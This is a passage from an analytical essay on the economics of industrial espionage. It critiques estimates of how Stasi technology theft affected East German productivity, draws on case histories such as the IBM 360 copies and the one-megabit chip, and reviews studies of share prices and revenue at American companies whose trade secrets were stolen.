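where A is an industry's TFP and S/Y measures deliveries as in the main equation. The second coefficient means that an industry with unusually high productivity grows more slowly afterwards, by about half of its lead over three years. One reason would be that it has less left to copy.

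Suppose deliveries rise by one standard deviation, 1.4 items per million euros, for three years and then return to normal. TFP rises by 1.4 × 0.027, or 0.038 log points, about 3.8 percent. Over the next three years, growth is lower by 0.498 × 0.038, so about half of the gain remains. After another three years, about a quarter remains. If deliveries stay at the higher level, every three years add a new 0.038 while about half of the accumulated gain fades, and the total gain levels off at 0.038 / 0.498, or 0.076 log points.

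| Years after the first deliveries ended | Gain from one burst (log points) | Gain from a steady inflow (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 6 | 0.019 | 0.057 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.066 |
| 12 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.076 |

On these numbers, steady spying makes an industry about 7.6 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been, but does not permanently raise its growth rate. The gains from a theft fade because factories would have reached the same point a few years later by other means. In an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, Meyersson similarly called espionage a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

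The coefficient of −0.498 is the weak point, because the method tends to show gains fading even when they last. The equation includes a constant for each industry, which has to be estimated from that industry's short history. For example, an industry whose productivity over five periods is 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10 has made one permanent gain. But its productivity grew by an average of 5 in the period after a level of 0, and by 0 in the period after a level of 10. A regression with a constant therefore gives a coefficient of −0.5, which implies that half of any gain disappears each period.

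Economists call this Nickell bias, after Nickell's 1981 article on it. It shrinks as the number of periods grows, and Glitz and Meyersson expect it to be small because their panel is relatively long. Each industry has 15 observations, but they overlap and span only 17 years, or between five and six separate three-year periods. If productivity changed at random, with no tendency for gains to fade, 15 overlapping observations per industry should give a coefficient of about −0.49 in a large sample of industries, which is almost exactly the estimate. The match is partly luck, because the actual equation includes other variables and the data cover only 16 industries, but the coefficient is poor evidence that gains halved every three years.

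Some fading is probably real. In the 2017 version with one-year periods, the coefficient on the initial TFP gap is −0.261, while the same bias would account for only about −0.15. Errors in measured productivity could explain part of the rest, since a year in which productivity is overstated tends to be followed by an apparent slowdown. Adding a separate time trend for each industry to the three-year version moves the coefficient from −0.589 to −1.201, which would mean that any change in the gap more than reverses within three years. The coefficient is too sensitive to the choice of controls to support a precise rate of decay.

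The estimated effect of an item on the gap is larger with three-year periods than with one-year or five-year periods. This could mean that gains build up and then fade, but the five-year estimate is too imprecise to tell. It is −0.034 with a standard error of 0.022, which is compatible with anything from no effect to a larger effect than the main estimate.

Halving every three years is therefore best treated as the fast end of the range. The rate at which gains fade also affects whether continued spying raises growth. If gains did not fade at all, a steady inflow would add 0.038 log points every three years, or about 1.3 percent a year, and so would raise growth for as long as it continued.

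### What the spying displaced

East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 paper, one more item of stolen information per million euros of output lowered patent applications over the next three years by 0.115 per million euros, compared with an average of 0.313 (bootstrap p-value 0.074). West German patenting did not change.

How much this crowding out lowers productivity depends on what the lost patents would have been worth. In the equation for East German TFP, one more patent application per million euros raises TFP by 0.058 log points. Each stolen item therefore raises TFP directly by 0.027 and lowers it through lost patents by 0.115 × 0.058, or 0.0067, which cancels about a quarter of the gain. But the 0.058 has a standard error of 0.044, so the true loss could be close to zero or more than half of the direct gain.

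Patents may also exaggerate or understate the loss of research. An engineer who spends a year adapting a copied design does useful work without producing anything new to patent. But a country that stops doing its own research loses skills as well as inventions, and those losses may take longer than three years to appear.

The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's technical espionage, considers the harm to East Germany's own research decisive. She argues that easy access to secrets discouraged investment in research and that secrecy itself got in the way of scientific work. Glitz and Meyersson agree that espionage crowded out research but conclude that the program was a success overall. The two views are compatible for the years up to 1989, since the crowding out offset only a quarter of the gain. After reunification, East German firms lost their supply of stolen technology and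 had to compete with companies that had decades of experience in research. Glitz and Meyersson leave open whether reliance on stolen technology contributed to the East German firms' poor performance.

### East Germany without its spies

Glitz and Meyersson estimated the total effect by setting deliveries to zero in every industry and using their equations to predict East German productivity three years at a time. They did this once with East German patenting unchanged and once with higher patenting, since stolen technology would no longer displace it.

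The productivity gap between West and East Germany, averaged across industries weighted by employment, widened from 1.13 log points in 1972 to 1.21 in 1979, then narrowed to 1.06 in 1989. Without espionage, the 1989 gap would have been about 0.083 log points wider if East German research had stayed the same, and about 0.061 wider if research had increased in response. Here too, the crowding out of research cancels about a quarter of the gain from espionage.

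Later versions of the study give larger totals, and different publications have expressed the same total in different ways:

| Source | Effect of removing espionage, as stated | In log points | East German productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitz and Meyersson, June 2017 | Gap 6.3 percentage points larger | 0.061 | 5.9% lower |
| BSE Focus | Gap 9.5% bigger | 0.061 | 5.9% lower |
| ITIF, 2020 | Productivity 10.3% lower | 0.109 | 10.3% lower |
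| Glitz and Meyersson, 2020 | East-to-West ratio 13.3% lower | 0.143 | 13.3% lower |

The first two rows are the same result. In 1989 West German industry was 189 percent more productive than East German industry, and widening the gap by 0.061 log points would have made that about 207 percent. The increase is 18 percentage points, not 6.3, because 6.3 is the percentage increase in the ratio of West to East German productivity. The 9.5 percent that BSE Focus gives is the percentage increase from 189 to 207.

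The third row comes from *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020), a note by ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, on a working paper version of the study. The fourth comes from the published abstract of Glitz and Meyersson. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) restated that figure as a productivity difference more than 13 percent larger, which is not quite right. If the East-to-West ratio is 13.3 percent lower, the West-to-East ratio is 15.3 percent higher.

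The rise from 0.061 to 0.143 log points is a real change in the estimate. Different capital shares explain little of it, because they move the main coefficient only from −0.049 to −0.052. The equation behind the simulation probably matters more. The 2017 simulation uses the equation for East German growth, and the formula for a steady inflow nearly reproduces it. Average deliveries of 1.52 items, times 0.027, divided by 0.498, give 0.083. The same formula gives 0.14, close to the published figure, with the coefficients 0.052 and 0.564 from the 2020 appendix's equation for the gap with West Germany. If that is the explanation, the larger total includes everything that narrowed the gap after heavy spying, including any slowdown in West Germany.

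Both totals also depend on how quickly gains fade. With the 2017 coefficient of 0.027 and no fading, five three-year periods of average deliveries would add up to about 0.2 log points. Provided the estimated effect of an item is right, the bias in the decay estimate therefore makes both totals too small, if anything.

East German electronics gained a lot from espionage but still did not catch up with the West. West German electronics was 376 percent more productive than East German electronics in 1972 and 416 percent more productive in 1989, even though more than half of all stolen items concerned that industry. The 2017 simulation estimates that the 1989 gap would have been 562 percent without espionage, or 603 percent if research had not responded. The lower estimate implies that East German electronics would have been about 22 percent less productive without its spies.

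This is the least reliable of the simulated results. Deliveries on electronics averaged 5.3 items per million euros of output and typically varied by only 0.6, so setting them to zero goes far beyond anything that happened. The simulation also applies the same benefit per item to electronics as to every other industry, although the estimates by distance from the frontier suggest that items were worth less to industries that far behind.

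### The claimed return of 500 to 1

ITIF's 2020 note says that espionage returned over 500 to 1, because a program costing 11 million euros created 5.8 billion euros in gains. Glitz and Meyersson also call the return very high in their 2017 paper, but they say a full cost-benefit analysis is beyond its scope, mainly because reliable information on costs is lacking.

At that stage, they estimated the benefit at 4.6 billion euros for 1988, at 1995 prices. They divided the actual output of the 16 industries, 74.7 billion euros, by 1.065 to remove the effect of espionage, then subtracted the result from actual output. For the cost, they cite the last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, who told a parliamentary committee that the branch's annual operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. At the unofficial exchange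 rate of 4.4 to 1, the two sums together come to 17.5 million West German marks, or about 11 million euros at 1995 prices, which matches ITIF's figure.

That budget is a poor measure of what the technology cost. It covers the whole foreign intelligence branch, including political spying, which inflates it. But it covers only operations, so it may not include the salaries of the 260 full-time staff in the science and technology sector. It also leaves out what research institutes and factories spent on making stolen designs work.

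Macrakis says East Germany's push into advanced computing, which included a memory chip project, required far more spending on both spies and embargoed goods than earlier efforts had.

The benefit is even less certain than the cost. The Stasi made its own estimates, and they give very different ratios for the same budget:

| Estimate of the benefit | Amount | Return on the operating budget |
|---|---|---|
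| Later working paper, as reported by ITIF | 5.8 billion euros | About 530 to 1 |
| Glitz and Meyersson, June 2017 | 4.6 billion euros | About 415 to 1 |
| Stasi estimate for the late 1980s | 1.5 billion East German marks a year | About 20 to 1 |
| Stasi estimate of research costs saved | 75 million East German marks | About 1 to 1, if annual |

The Stasi's figures use the unofficial exchange rate, which may undervalue what an East German mark could buy at home, and it is unclear what period the 75 million covers. Saved research costs are also a narrower measure than added output. Still, the Stasi claimed only a small fraction of the gain that the econometric estimate implies, even though it had strong reasons to promote its usefulness.

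Counting the missing costs would probably not turn the program into a loss. If the true cost was 20 times the operating budget, the June 2017 benefit would still be about 20 times that cost. The more serious doubt is whether the program produced any benefit, because the benefit figure depends on the estimated effect of spying on East German productivity. That estimate has a bootstrap p-value of 0.058 and assumes that spying caused the productivity gains.

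## Case histories of stolen technology in the Soviet bloc

For the few thefts that historians have traced, archives sometimes show whether an engineer used a particular document, which the regressions on the Stasi's files cannot show.

Macrakis (2009), in *Science and the Stasi*, likens the Stasi's science and technology sector to a secret mail-order business from which scientists could order Western products. The harder work came after delivery, when the recipients had to figure out how the product functioned and adapt it to East German machines and materials. Once a prototype worked, a factory had to make it in quantity at an acceptable cost and without too many rejects.

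### The IBM 360

In 1964, IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers that differed in power but ran the same software and shared equipment such as punched-card machines. The same year, the East German leadership approved a plan for a computer industry. East German engineers first developed their own machine, the Robotron 300. Then, as Donig recounts in *Vorbild und Klassenfeind* (2009), East Germany and the Soviet Union pushed for ESER, a joint Eastern bloc family of computers modelled on the 360.

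The main method was reverse engineering, studying a finished machine to work out how to build an equivalent. By 1970 East German engineers had done this with more than a dozen computers, including the 360. By 1973 the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year, according to Macrakis, quoted by Glitz and Meyersson. With slight changes, ESER computers could run IBM's software.

Only part of this was theft. East Germany bought IBM computers openly where the Western embargo allowed it, and obtained the rest through spies and smugglers. In 1967 the government approved the import of several large IBM machines, along with a computing centre near Dresden where engineers could study them. A state agency joined the association of IBM users in Western Europe and so gained full access to IBM's European program library. IBM trained East German specialists in Paris, and later in West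 Germany and Austria.

The official in charge of introducing computers estimated that importing the software would cost 250 million marks, while developing it at home would cost a billion. This is the clearest figure for what copying the IBM 360 saved, but it is a forecast by someone making the case for IBM, and much of the saving depended on access that IBM provided.

Copying also had drawbacks, and Donig notes that some scientists warned early on that it would harm East German research. The government steered users towards IBM-compatible machines and for a time made IBM the model for almost every computer. Some original work continued. Robotron, for example, wrote a package of business software before the West German company SAP sold something similar, but such projects were exceptions.

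Copying also meant starting late, and the Eastern bloc was still working on its version of the IBM 360 when IBM announced the 360's successor in 1970. In the mid-1980s Robotron had about 65,000 employees and still could not make enough up-to-date computers, so the East German government let firms buy Western personal computers from state second-hand shops.

### The one-megabit chip

The one-megabit memory chip was supposed to show that East Germany was catching up. Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, ordered documents and samples from the Stasi. Macrakis traced his order through the Stasi's database, and Glitz and Meyersson reproduce the trail. The project's dates come from *Made in GDR*, a newspaper article (Park 2019).

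| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February 1986 | The Politburo decides to develop the chip |
| 27 November 1986 | Biermann places his order, for delivery in 1987 |
| 27 May 1988 | An agent code-named Zelter delivers information on making highly integrated circuits |
| 22 June 1988 | The Stasi receives a sample of a one-megabit memory chip |
| 3 September 1988 | An agent code-named Joker obtains the technology for the chip |
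| 12 September 1988 | Engineers present a working chip to Erich Honecker, the East German leader |
| 1989 | Pilot production begins |

The last delivery arrived nine days before the presentation, so it cannot have shaped the chip that Honecker saw. The two earlier ones came less than four months before it, which left very little time to design a working chip. Park says the stolen Siemens and Toshiba designs did not fit the equipment in East German factories, so the engineers never used them and developed their own. The article gives no source for this, but the dates make it plausible. Material that arrived earlier could still have helped, as could the Western computers, machines and ceramic casings that East Germany bought through countries such as India and Vietnam.

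Stolen samples were also becoming less useful. Engineers could copy older chips by studying their layout under a microscope. Once chips reached about a megabit, their structures were so small that copiers needed elaborate electrical measurements as well, and copying a chip took more work than designing one.

The previous generation of chip is a better test of what possession was worth, because East Germany had nearly all the foreign technology it could want. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin 2008) describes how Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electronics trader who acquired embargoed technology for the Stasi, agreed in 1985 to pay Toshiba 25 million West German marks for the equipment and know-how to make 256-kilobit chips. Toshiba supported the project enthusiastically. Two years later the CIA revealed that Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union lathes for making quieter submarine propellers. Fearing another scandal,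 Toshiba offered to refund 95 percent of the money if the East Germans destroyed the evidence, including the chip designs. Ronneberger broke copies of the templates and put them in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched, but he kept the originals.

If Toshiba paid the refund in full, the know-how cost 1.25 million marks. Factories struggled to create the sterile rooms needed to make the chips, and shortages elsewhere in the planned economy delayed mass production. Engineers in Erfurt had similar trouble with a 64-kilobit chip, even though Toshiba had supplied complete documentation. Toshiba had altered the design to hide its origin, which made the chip harder to put into production, and in 1987 the reject rate was high enough to endanger the next year's economic plan.

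Zatlin's figures show how this affected costs, and the DDR Museum in Berlin gives a ratio for the megabit chip. Amounts are in East German marks.

| Memory chip | East German cost or price | Price elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 kilobits, 1985 | 5.50–6.50 | 2.70–3.20 (South Korean offer) | About 2 |
| 256 kilobits, late 1980s | More than 566 | 18–54 (Western Europe) | 10 to 31 |
| 1 megabit | – | – | About 100 |

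Part of the rise is normal, because the newer chips were at an earlier stage of production, when any manufacturer has high costs and many rejects. The ratio in the middle row also depends on the official exchange rate. At the black-market rate of about 5 to 1, it falls to between 8 and 23. The government sold the 256-kilobit chip to its own factories for 17 marks, a loss of about 549 marks on each. Zatlin says even this price compared badly with Western prices, but by his own conversion it was slightly lower.

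Low volume was also a problem. According to Park, East Germany made about 35,000 megabit chips in all and planned to make 100,000 a year from 1990 or 1991, as many as Toshiba made in a day. By the museum's account, Toshiba had already been mass-producing its chip for two years.

Zatlin puts the cost of developing East Germany's microelectronics industry at 14 billion West German marks. Other accounts give the same number in East German marks, or just under 4 billion West German marks at the official rate. Either sum is far more than the documents were worth. One valuation puts everything Carl Zeiss Jena received from the Stasi between 1977 and 1989 at just over 8 million West German marks.

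### Secrecy, copying and the planned economy

In *Seduced by Secrets*, Macrakis argues that the Stasi was good at collecting technology, but that the programme failed when East Germany tried to integrate what the Stasi had collected. She blames the weak economy and the Stasi itself, which became so absorbed in running agents and catching spies that it lost sight of what the technology was for. She also argues that the Stasi overestimated what stolen technology could do, and that secrecy and copying harmed East German research.

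The archives contain examples of secrecy hindering industry. To protect suppliers, officials had the nameplates and descriptions removed from smuggled machines so that the engineers using them would not know who had made them. At Carl Zeiss Jena, the Stasi set the security rules. Party officials had promised that military inventions would spill over into civilian production, but the historian Buthmann finds that the excessive secrecy of the arms business spread there instead. East Germany also hoped to sell complete chip factories abroad, but in 1989 officials decided that it could do so only if the buyer would not learn where the equipment came from.

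Zatlin's account is harsher on the spies. Ronneberger paid 30 to 80 percent above the going rate for embargoed goods, and his office leaked information. When a new supplier delivered quickly and without trouble, Ronneberger's case officer took this as a sign that the man worked for Western intelligence. The Stasi set traps for a year, found nothing, treated the lack of evidence as suspicious and banned Ronneberger from dealing with the supplier. Zatlin argues that even the successes achieved little, because a chip maker has to master one generation before it can make the next. East Germany began mass-producing 16-bit processors about four and a half years after West Germany and seven and a half after the United States.

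It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to theft and how much to central planning. *How East Germany lost the battle for technology*, an essay from Engelsberg Ideas, describes production lines for televisions and cassette recorders that East Germany bought openly from Toshiba in the early 1980s. The lines produced goods, but an official involved recalled that customers got two or three models where Western shops had twenty. Nobody had to hide where the lines came from, so secrecy cannot be the whole explanation.

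### Success or failure

The economists Glitz and Meyersson call the programme a success because East German industry was more productive than it would have been without the spies. Macrakis calls it a failure because theft did not give East Germany the ability to catch up. Both can be right, and Macrakis herself does not seem to have seen a contradiction. Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off—Until it Backfired* (2017) quotes her as saying that the economists had "basically quantified" her own findings, and that the next step was to study how individual firms used what they received.

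The technological lag in microelectronics fits both views. An official comparison in 1977 put East Germany six to seven years behind the leaders in digital memory chips and processors, and in the late 1980s experts still put the lag at about five to seven years. The attempt to catch up failed, as Zatlin would say, but the leaders were improving fast, and East Germany had to improve about as quickly to avoid falling further behind. Glitz and Meyersson's simulation, in which electronics falls much further behind without espionage, suggests that stolen technology helped it keep pace. East Germany did worse commercially. According to Park, its share of world electronics production fell from 0.8 to 0.4 percent in the country's last ten years, and a secret study by a state economics institute concluded that the megabit chip had left other parts of the industry short of money.

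Zatlin also claims more broadly that the Stasi's many successes failed to improve the East German economy. This claim does contradict Glitz and Meyersson's econometric result, but his evidence is too narrow to support it. He follows one agent in one industry, electronics, and their estimate changes little when they exclude that industry.

The two accounts cover different operations. Ronneberger worked for the Stasi's economic department, whereas the econometric study counts deliveries to the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, so the count probably omits most of what he smuggled. If smuggled machines reached the same industries in the same years as stolen documents, some of the gain that the regressions attribute to the documents may have come from the machines.

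The choice of cases also favours failures. The megabit chip is famous because it was a prestige project that went wrong. In an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, Macrakis lists the "reinvention" of polyurethane, a plastic, among the early successes, but no comparably detailed history of a chemical theft seems to have shaped the debate. The choice also depends on which files survived. The foreign branch destroyed most of its records, and Macrakis could reconstruct the career of Hans Rehder, a West German physicist and one of the era's best industrial sources, only because he happened to report to a different department.

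### Soviet computers and the atomic bomb

The Soviet Union backed the choice of IBM as the model for ESER. It had the resources to keep building other computers, so it risked less than its allies. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland had to adapt or abandon their own designs, and Donig says they felt the decision had been forced on them.

How much time the Soviet Union saved by copying IBM's computers depends on how good its own designs would have become. McVey, in *Computing in Russia*, describes Soviet designers who believed they were leading the world and remembered the decision to copy as a betrayal. These designers had a stake in the question, and a Soviet-designed series would have needed its own software, which was the most expensive part. But copying the computers did not give the bloc a company like IBM. In 1968 the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov told East German colleagues that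 the socialist countries needed such a company, working across the whole bloc, to produce an operating system and applications.

The atomic bomb is the usual example of stolen technology that benefited the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The design closely followed the American plutonium bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it at Los Alamos, described to Soviet intelligence. Historians commonly estimate that the intelligence saved one to two years. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet project, judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it.

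This case has something close to a counterfactual, because Soviet physicists were also working on a lighter and more powerful design of their own. They tested it in September 1951, two years after the copy. The comparison is imperfect, because what they learned from building the copy may have sped up their own design, while the time they spent on the copy may have delayed that design.

The year or two saved on the bomb is not obviously more than the Soviet Union saved by copying IBM, but the bomb gave the Soviet government what it wanted. Several conditions helped. A copy of a 1945 bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1949, whereas a 256-kilobit chip lost most of its value within a few years as Japanese firms cut the price from 25 dollars to 2. The Soviet government needed only a few bombs and would pay almost anything for them, so high costs and low output mattered much less than they did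 at Robotron. Fuchs was also a physicist who understood the work and could provide explanations that don't come with a stolen sample.

The recipients mattered at least as much as the stolen information. Soviet physicists were good enough to check it and to solve the problems it left open, and the state gave them absolute priority. The Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and that work probably determined how long the bomb took more than the design did.

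Secrecy in the Soviet atomic bomb project was at least as strict as in East Germany, which counts against the argument that secrecy ruined the Stasi's programme. One difference is that Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, read the intelligence himself and could direct research accordingly, even though most of his colleagues did not know where his ideas came from. Secrecy may do less damage when the person who reads the stolen material also directs its use. This is a guess based on two very different programmes, and neither shows what would have happened under the other's rules.

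## Share prices and company accounts after a theft

Researchers have nothing like the Stasi's files for the thefts of the past thirty years, so most of the evidence on theft from American companies comes from the victims' share prices and accounts. On average, share prices hardly move when investors learn of a theft, but the victims' revenue ends up about 40 percent lower in the following years than one would otherwise expect.

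### What an abnormal return is

A share price moves every day for reasons unrelated to theft. To isolate the effect of an announcement, researchers calculate an abnormal return, which is the share's actual return minus the return they would have expected. A common version is

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

where R is the share's return that day, M is the return of the whole market, and a and b describe how the share usually moves. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. If the market falls by 1 percent, the share should fall by 1.2 percent. If it falls by 2 percent instead, the abnormal return is −0.8 percent.

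Searle and Vivian estimate each share's usual behaviour from trading between 250 and 30 days before the announcement, so that news of the theft can't affect the estimate. They then add up the abnormal returns over several days around the announcement, to include the effects of early leaks and slow reactions. They average these totals across firms so that unrelated news tends to cancel out.

An abnormal return only measures a change in what investors expect. If they have already seen the damage in the firm's sales, or assume that every large company occasionally has secrets stolen, they learn little from the announcement. Event studies also can't detect a loss that is very small relative to the firm. A secret worth $10 million is 0.1 percent of the value of a $10 billion company.

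### Small reactions to most thefts

Carr and Gorman published the first such study in 2001. According to Searle and Vivian, it covered 11 cases and found an average abnormal return of −0.89 percent on the day of the announcement, significant at the 5 percent level. With so few cases, a 10 percent fall at a single company could produce that average by itself.

Searle and Vivian studied 103 announcements between 1996 and 2020, covering every listed victim they could find in federal criminal cases and match to share prices. They found no significant overall effect. Under their most detailed model of expected returns, the average abnormal return was +0.17 percent over the three days around the announcement, −0.05 percent over 11 days and −0.49 percent over 21 days. Searle (2021) called the market "remarkably nonplussed" in *Do trade secrets matter*, a blog post about the study.

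The result is not very precise. The p-values that Searle and Vivian report for their subgroups imply a standard error of roughly 0.7 percentage points for the 11-day average, so the true average could be anywhere from about −1.4 to +1.3 percent. That range rules out a large average loss, but not a loss as big as the one Carr and Gorman found.

The lack of a share price reaction is also weak evidence about the value of the typical secret. Using figures argued in court or implied by sentences, Searle and Vivian estimated that the stolen secrets had an arithmetic mean value of about 95 million dollars, but a geometric mean, which is closer to the typical case, of only 2.7 million. If a company worth 10 billion dollars lost a secret worth 2.7 million, its share price should fall by about 0.03 percent. One would therefore expect no noticeable reaction even if investors fully believed the indictment.

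It is also hard to tell when investors learned of a theft. Searle and Vivian use the first public mention, which may be a court filing that few investors read, while Carr and Gorman used the dates of newswire and print reports. For the cases in both studies, the dates usually differ by four days or less, but in three cases they are at least 98 days apart. An 11-day window around an obscure filing would miss a price reaction that came with the newspaper story.

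The theft is also usually still an allegation when it is announced. At least one defendant pleaded guilty in 60 percent of the 214 cases from which Searle and Vivian drew their sample, leaving many in which investors could reasonably wait for the outcome. Investors do seem to react to court decisions. In 137 trade secret lawsuits, *Economic Outcomes of Corporate Espionage* found positive abnormal returns after favourable decisions and negative ones after unfavourable decisions. However, those returns measure the value of winning in court rather than the cost of the theft.

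### Thefts that did move the share price

Some thefts in Searle and Vivian's sample were followed by larger falls. The table shows their most detailed model's estimates of average abnormal returns over 11 days. Each p-value is for the difference between cases with and without the characteristic.

| Characteristic | Cases | Return with it | Return without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company among the defendants | 7 | −6.26% | 0.44% | 0.068 |
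| Secret worth at least 12 million dollars | 28 | −2.35% | 0.77% | 0.038 |
| Thief from outside the firm | 22 | −2.30% | 0.61% | 0.087 |
| Research spending at least 10% of sales | 37 | −1.20% | 0.66% | 0.150 |
| Foreign beneficiary | 53 | −0.30% | 0.24% | 0.684 |

The pattern makes sense, because a rival company can use a secret at once and losing a more valuable secret does more harm. But Searle and Vivian tested 15 characteristics, so one or two should pass the 10 percent level by chance. They describe the losses of research-intensive firms as statistically significant, but the result passes the 10 percent level in only two of their four tests.

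They also combined four characteristics into a severity index, with one point each for a corporate defendant, an outside thief, a valuable secret and a parallel civil lawsuit. Average returns fall steadily from +1.59 percent at a score of zero to −9.64 percent at four, with a p-value of 0.011. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these four had the most negative returns of the eight crime features they tested, so an index built from them was almost bound to show a strong relationship in the same data. At most seven cases can have the highest score, because only seven had a corporate defendant.

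One of those seven is AMSC, an American maker of wind turbine technology. Its Chinese customer Sinovel paid an AMSC employee for source code and used it in its own turbines. AMSC's abnormal return over the 11 days around the announcement in September 2011 was −15.35 percent. Without AMSC, the average for corporate defendants would be about −5 or −6 percent, depending on the model, and would be based on six firms.

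The AMSC case also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a theft from other causes of a company's losses. Sinovel, which had accounted for about three-quarters of AMSC's turnover, stopped accepting shipments in April 2011, five months before the theft became public. It owed AMSC $100 million and had contracted to buy another $700 million worth of goods and services. Prosecutors later blamed the theft for the loss of more than $1 billion in shareholder equity. The stolen code probably made it easier for Sinovel to leave, and one conspirator wrote as much in an email. But most of AMSC's loss came from losing Sinovel's business, and any firm that dependent on one buyer would have been in trouble when the buyer left, whatever the reason.

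By contrast, Apple's abnormal return over 11 days was +6.32 percent after news in January 2019 that an employee had allegedly stolen secrets from its self-driving car project. Apple's shares were recovering from a fall caused by poor iPhone sales, and the gain was unrelated to the alleged theft.

The row on foreign beneficiaries is the most relevant to state espionage. About half of the thefts stood to benefit someone abroad, and investors reacted to these much as they did to purely domestic ones. Searle and Vivian conclude that investors treat theft as a routine cost of doing business. This fairly describes the average case, but they add that share prices over a few days may miss a slow loss of competitiveness, which company accounts can help detect.

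### How the accounts are compared

Kao and Tadepalli follow the accounts of victim companies for years after a theft. They describe two earlier studies from 2024 as narrower. Michaelides and colleagues used 72 incidents to estimate how the stock market values trade secrets, and Curti and colleagues used 52 thefts to study how victims' innovation changed.

Kao and Tadepalli built their list from court records, about 3,000 Justice Department web pages, news reports, transcripts of companies' calls with investors, and announcements by security firms. They also used case lists compiled by think tanks, journalists and legal scholars. The list includes thefts of business information as well as technology. In one case, a manager at the sprinkler maker Orbit Irrigation gave its pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. The list leaves out thefts of customer data such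 as passwords, because these rarely give a competitor an advantage.

Of the 164 incidents, 126 were successful, meaning the information reached its intended recipient. China was the suspected beneficiary in 129 of the 164, or 79 percent. Semiconductors were the most frequent target, with 10 incidents, followed by plastics, paints and pharmaceuticals. Kao and Tadepalli could identify 142 victim firms. Of these, 108 had public accounts because they were listed on a stock exchange at some point or belonged to a listed company.

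They compare these victims with other firms in the same narrowly defined industry in the same year, using a sample of 23,830 firms. In simplified notation, the equation is

y(i, t) = γ(k) + α(i) + λ(j, t) + ε(i, t)

where i is the firm, j its industry and t the year.

- y is the logarithm of the firm's revenue or research spending.
- γ(k) is the effect k years after the theft began, with negative k for the years before it. It applies only to victims, and the study estimates it separately for each k.
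- α(i) is a constant for each firm, which absorbs permanent differences in size.
- λ(j, t) is a constant for each industry in each year, which absorbs booms and slumps that affect the whole industry.
- ε is everything else.

If chip makers' sales drop by 20 percent in a recession, λ accounts for the drop, and a robbed chip maker counts as harmed only if its sales fell by more than that. For firms robbed more than once, only the first theft counts.

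Within five years of the start of a successful theft, the victim's revenue was about 40 percent lower than that of comparable firms. The study measures revenue in logs, so if that figure is really 0.4 log points, the fall is closer to 33 percent. Revenue stayed low for the eight years that the main chart covers. Research spending fell by a similar amount, but later and less consistently. Kao and Tadepalli's December 2025 draft had put both declines at 40 to 50 percent without that qualification.

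Within four years, total assets were also about 30 percent lower, and intangible assets, such as patents and brands, were about 60 percent lower. Profit margins showed no clear change. If a Chinese copy had forced victims to cut their prices, margins should have narrowed, so the results fit better with victims losing customers or abandoning product lines.

The victims had not been falling behind in the four years before the theft, which is evidence against a long decline already under way. It doesn't rule out trouble that began around the time of the theft. An engineer who sees the company starting to struggle may look for a job elsewhere and take files with them.

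### Thefts that failed

Kao and Tadepalli address such problems with a placebo test on the 38 attempts in which the information never reached the recipient, usually because someone caught the thief first. The victims of these attempts showed no clear decline. The table gives average effects over all the years after a theft began, in log points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Successful thefts | Failed thefts | p-value for the difference |
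|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −0.276 (0.081) | −0.049 (0.116) | 0.003 |
| Research spending | −0.175 (0.109) | −0.003 (0.128) | 0.274 |
| Total assets | −0.158 (0.086) | −0.019 (0.122) | 0.182 |
| Intangible assets | −0.366 (0.164) | −0.042 (0.261) | 0.083 |

An effect of −0.276 log points is a fall of 24 percent. This fall is smaller than 40 percent because it includes the first few years, when little had happened.

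The placebo test supports the revenue result better than the research result. Revenue fell clearly after successful thefts, and the reported difference from failed ones is very unlikely to be due to chance. Research spending fell by an average of 16 percent after successful thefts, but neither that estimate nor its difference from the estimate for failed thefts is statistically significant. Kao and Tadepalli explain that the fall becomes large only many years after the theft, so averaging over all years hides it. This may be right, but the placebo test still does not confirm the research result.

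Even for revenue, the reported p-value is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If the two estimates were independent, their difference of 0.227 would have a standard error of about 0.14 and a p-value of about 0.11. A p-value of 0.003 requires a correlation of about 0.76 between the estimates, which is surprising for two separate groups of firms, even if they share some comparison firms. The result for failed thefts alone is compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in revenue to a 19 percent rise, and the lower end of that range matches the estimate for successful thefts.

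The reason is the small number of firms. The full dataset includes 38 failed thefts, but only about a quarter of the 108 listed victims, roughly 27 firms, could have provided accounts for this test.

The test also assumes that the two groups of victims would have developed similarly without the thefts. Luck often decides whether a thief gets away, which supports that assumption. Kao and Tadepalli also checked six characteristics of the two groups before the theft and found no statistically significant differences. But with so few firms, even large differences can be statistically insignificant. Typical revenue was about 80 percent higher at the firms that lost their secrets, and their gross margins averaged 41 percent, compared with 52 percent at the others. The lower margins might be a sign that these firms were weaker and could have declined anyway.

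### Which victims lost the most

The fall in revenue comes entirely from cases in which the victim claimed above-median damages. Kao and Tadepalli take this as a sign that theft hurts a firm when the stolen technology is critical to its competitive edge. In their December draft, they also called it evidence that theft caused the losses. They were right to drop that argument from the March 2026 version, because firms usually calculate damages after the fact, and a firm whose sales have collapsed can claim more, whatever caused the collapse.

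Revenue also fell more in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli's preferred explanation is that technology changes slowly in these industries, so a single process can support a firm for decades, whereas in fast-moving industries a stolen technology would soon have been obsolete anyway. They also suggest that firms in low-research industries may be less able to make up for a loss with new inventions, or may have thinner margins and so less room to absorb it.

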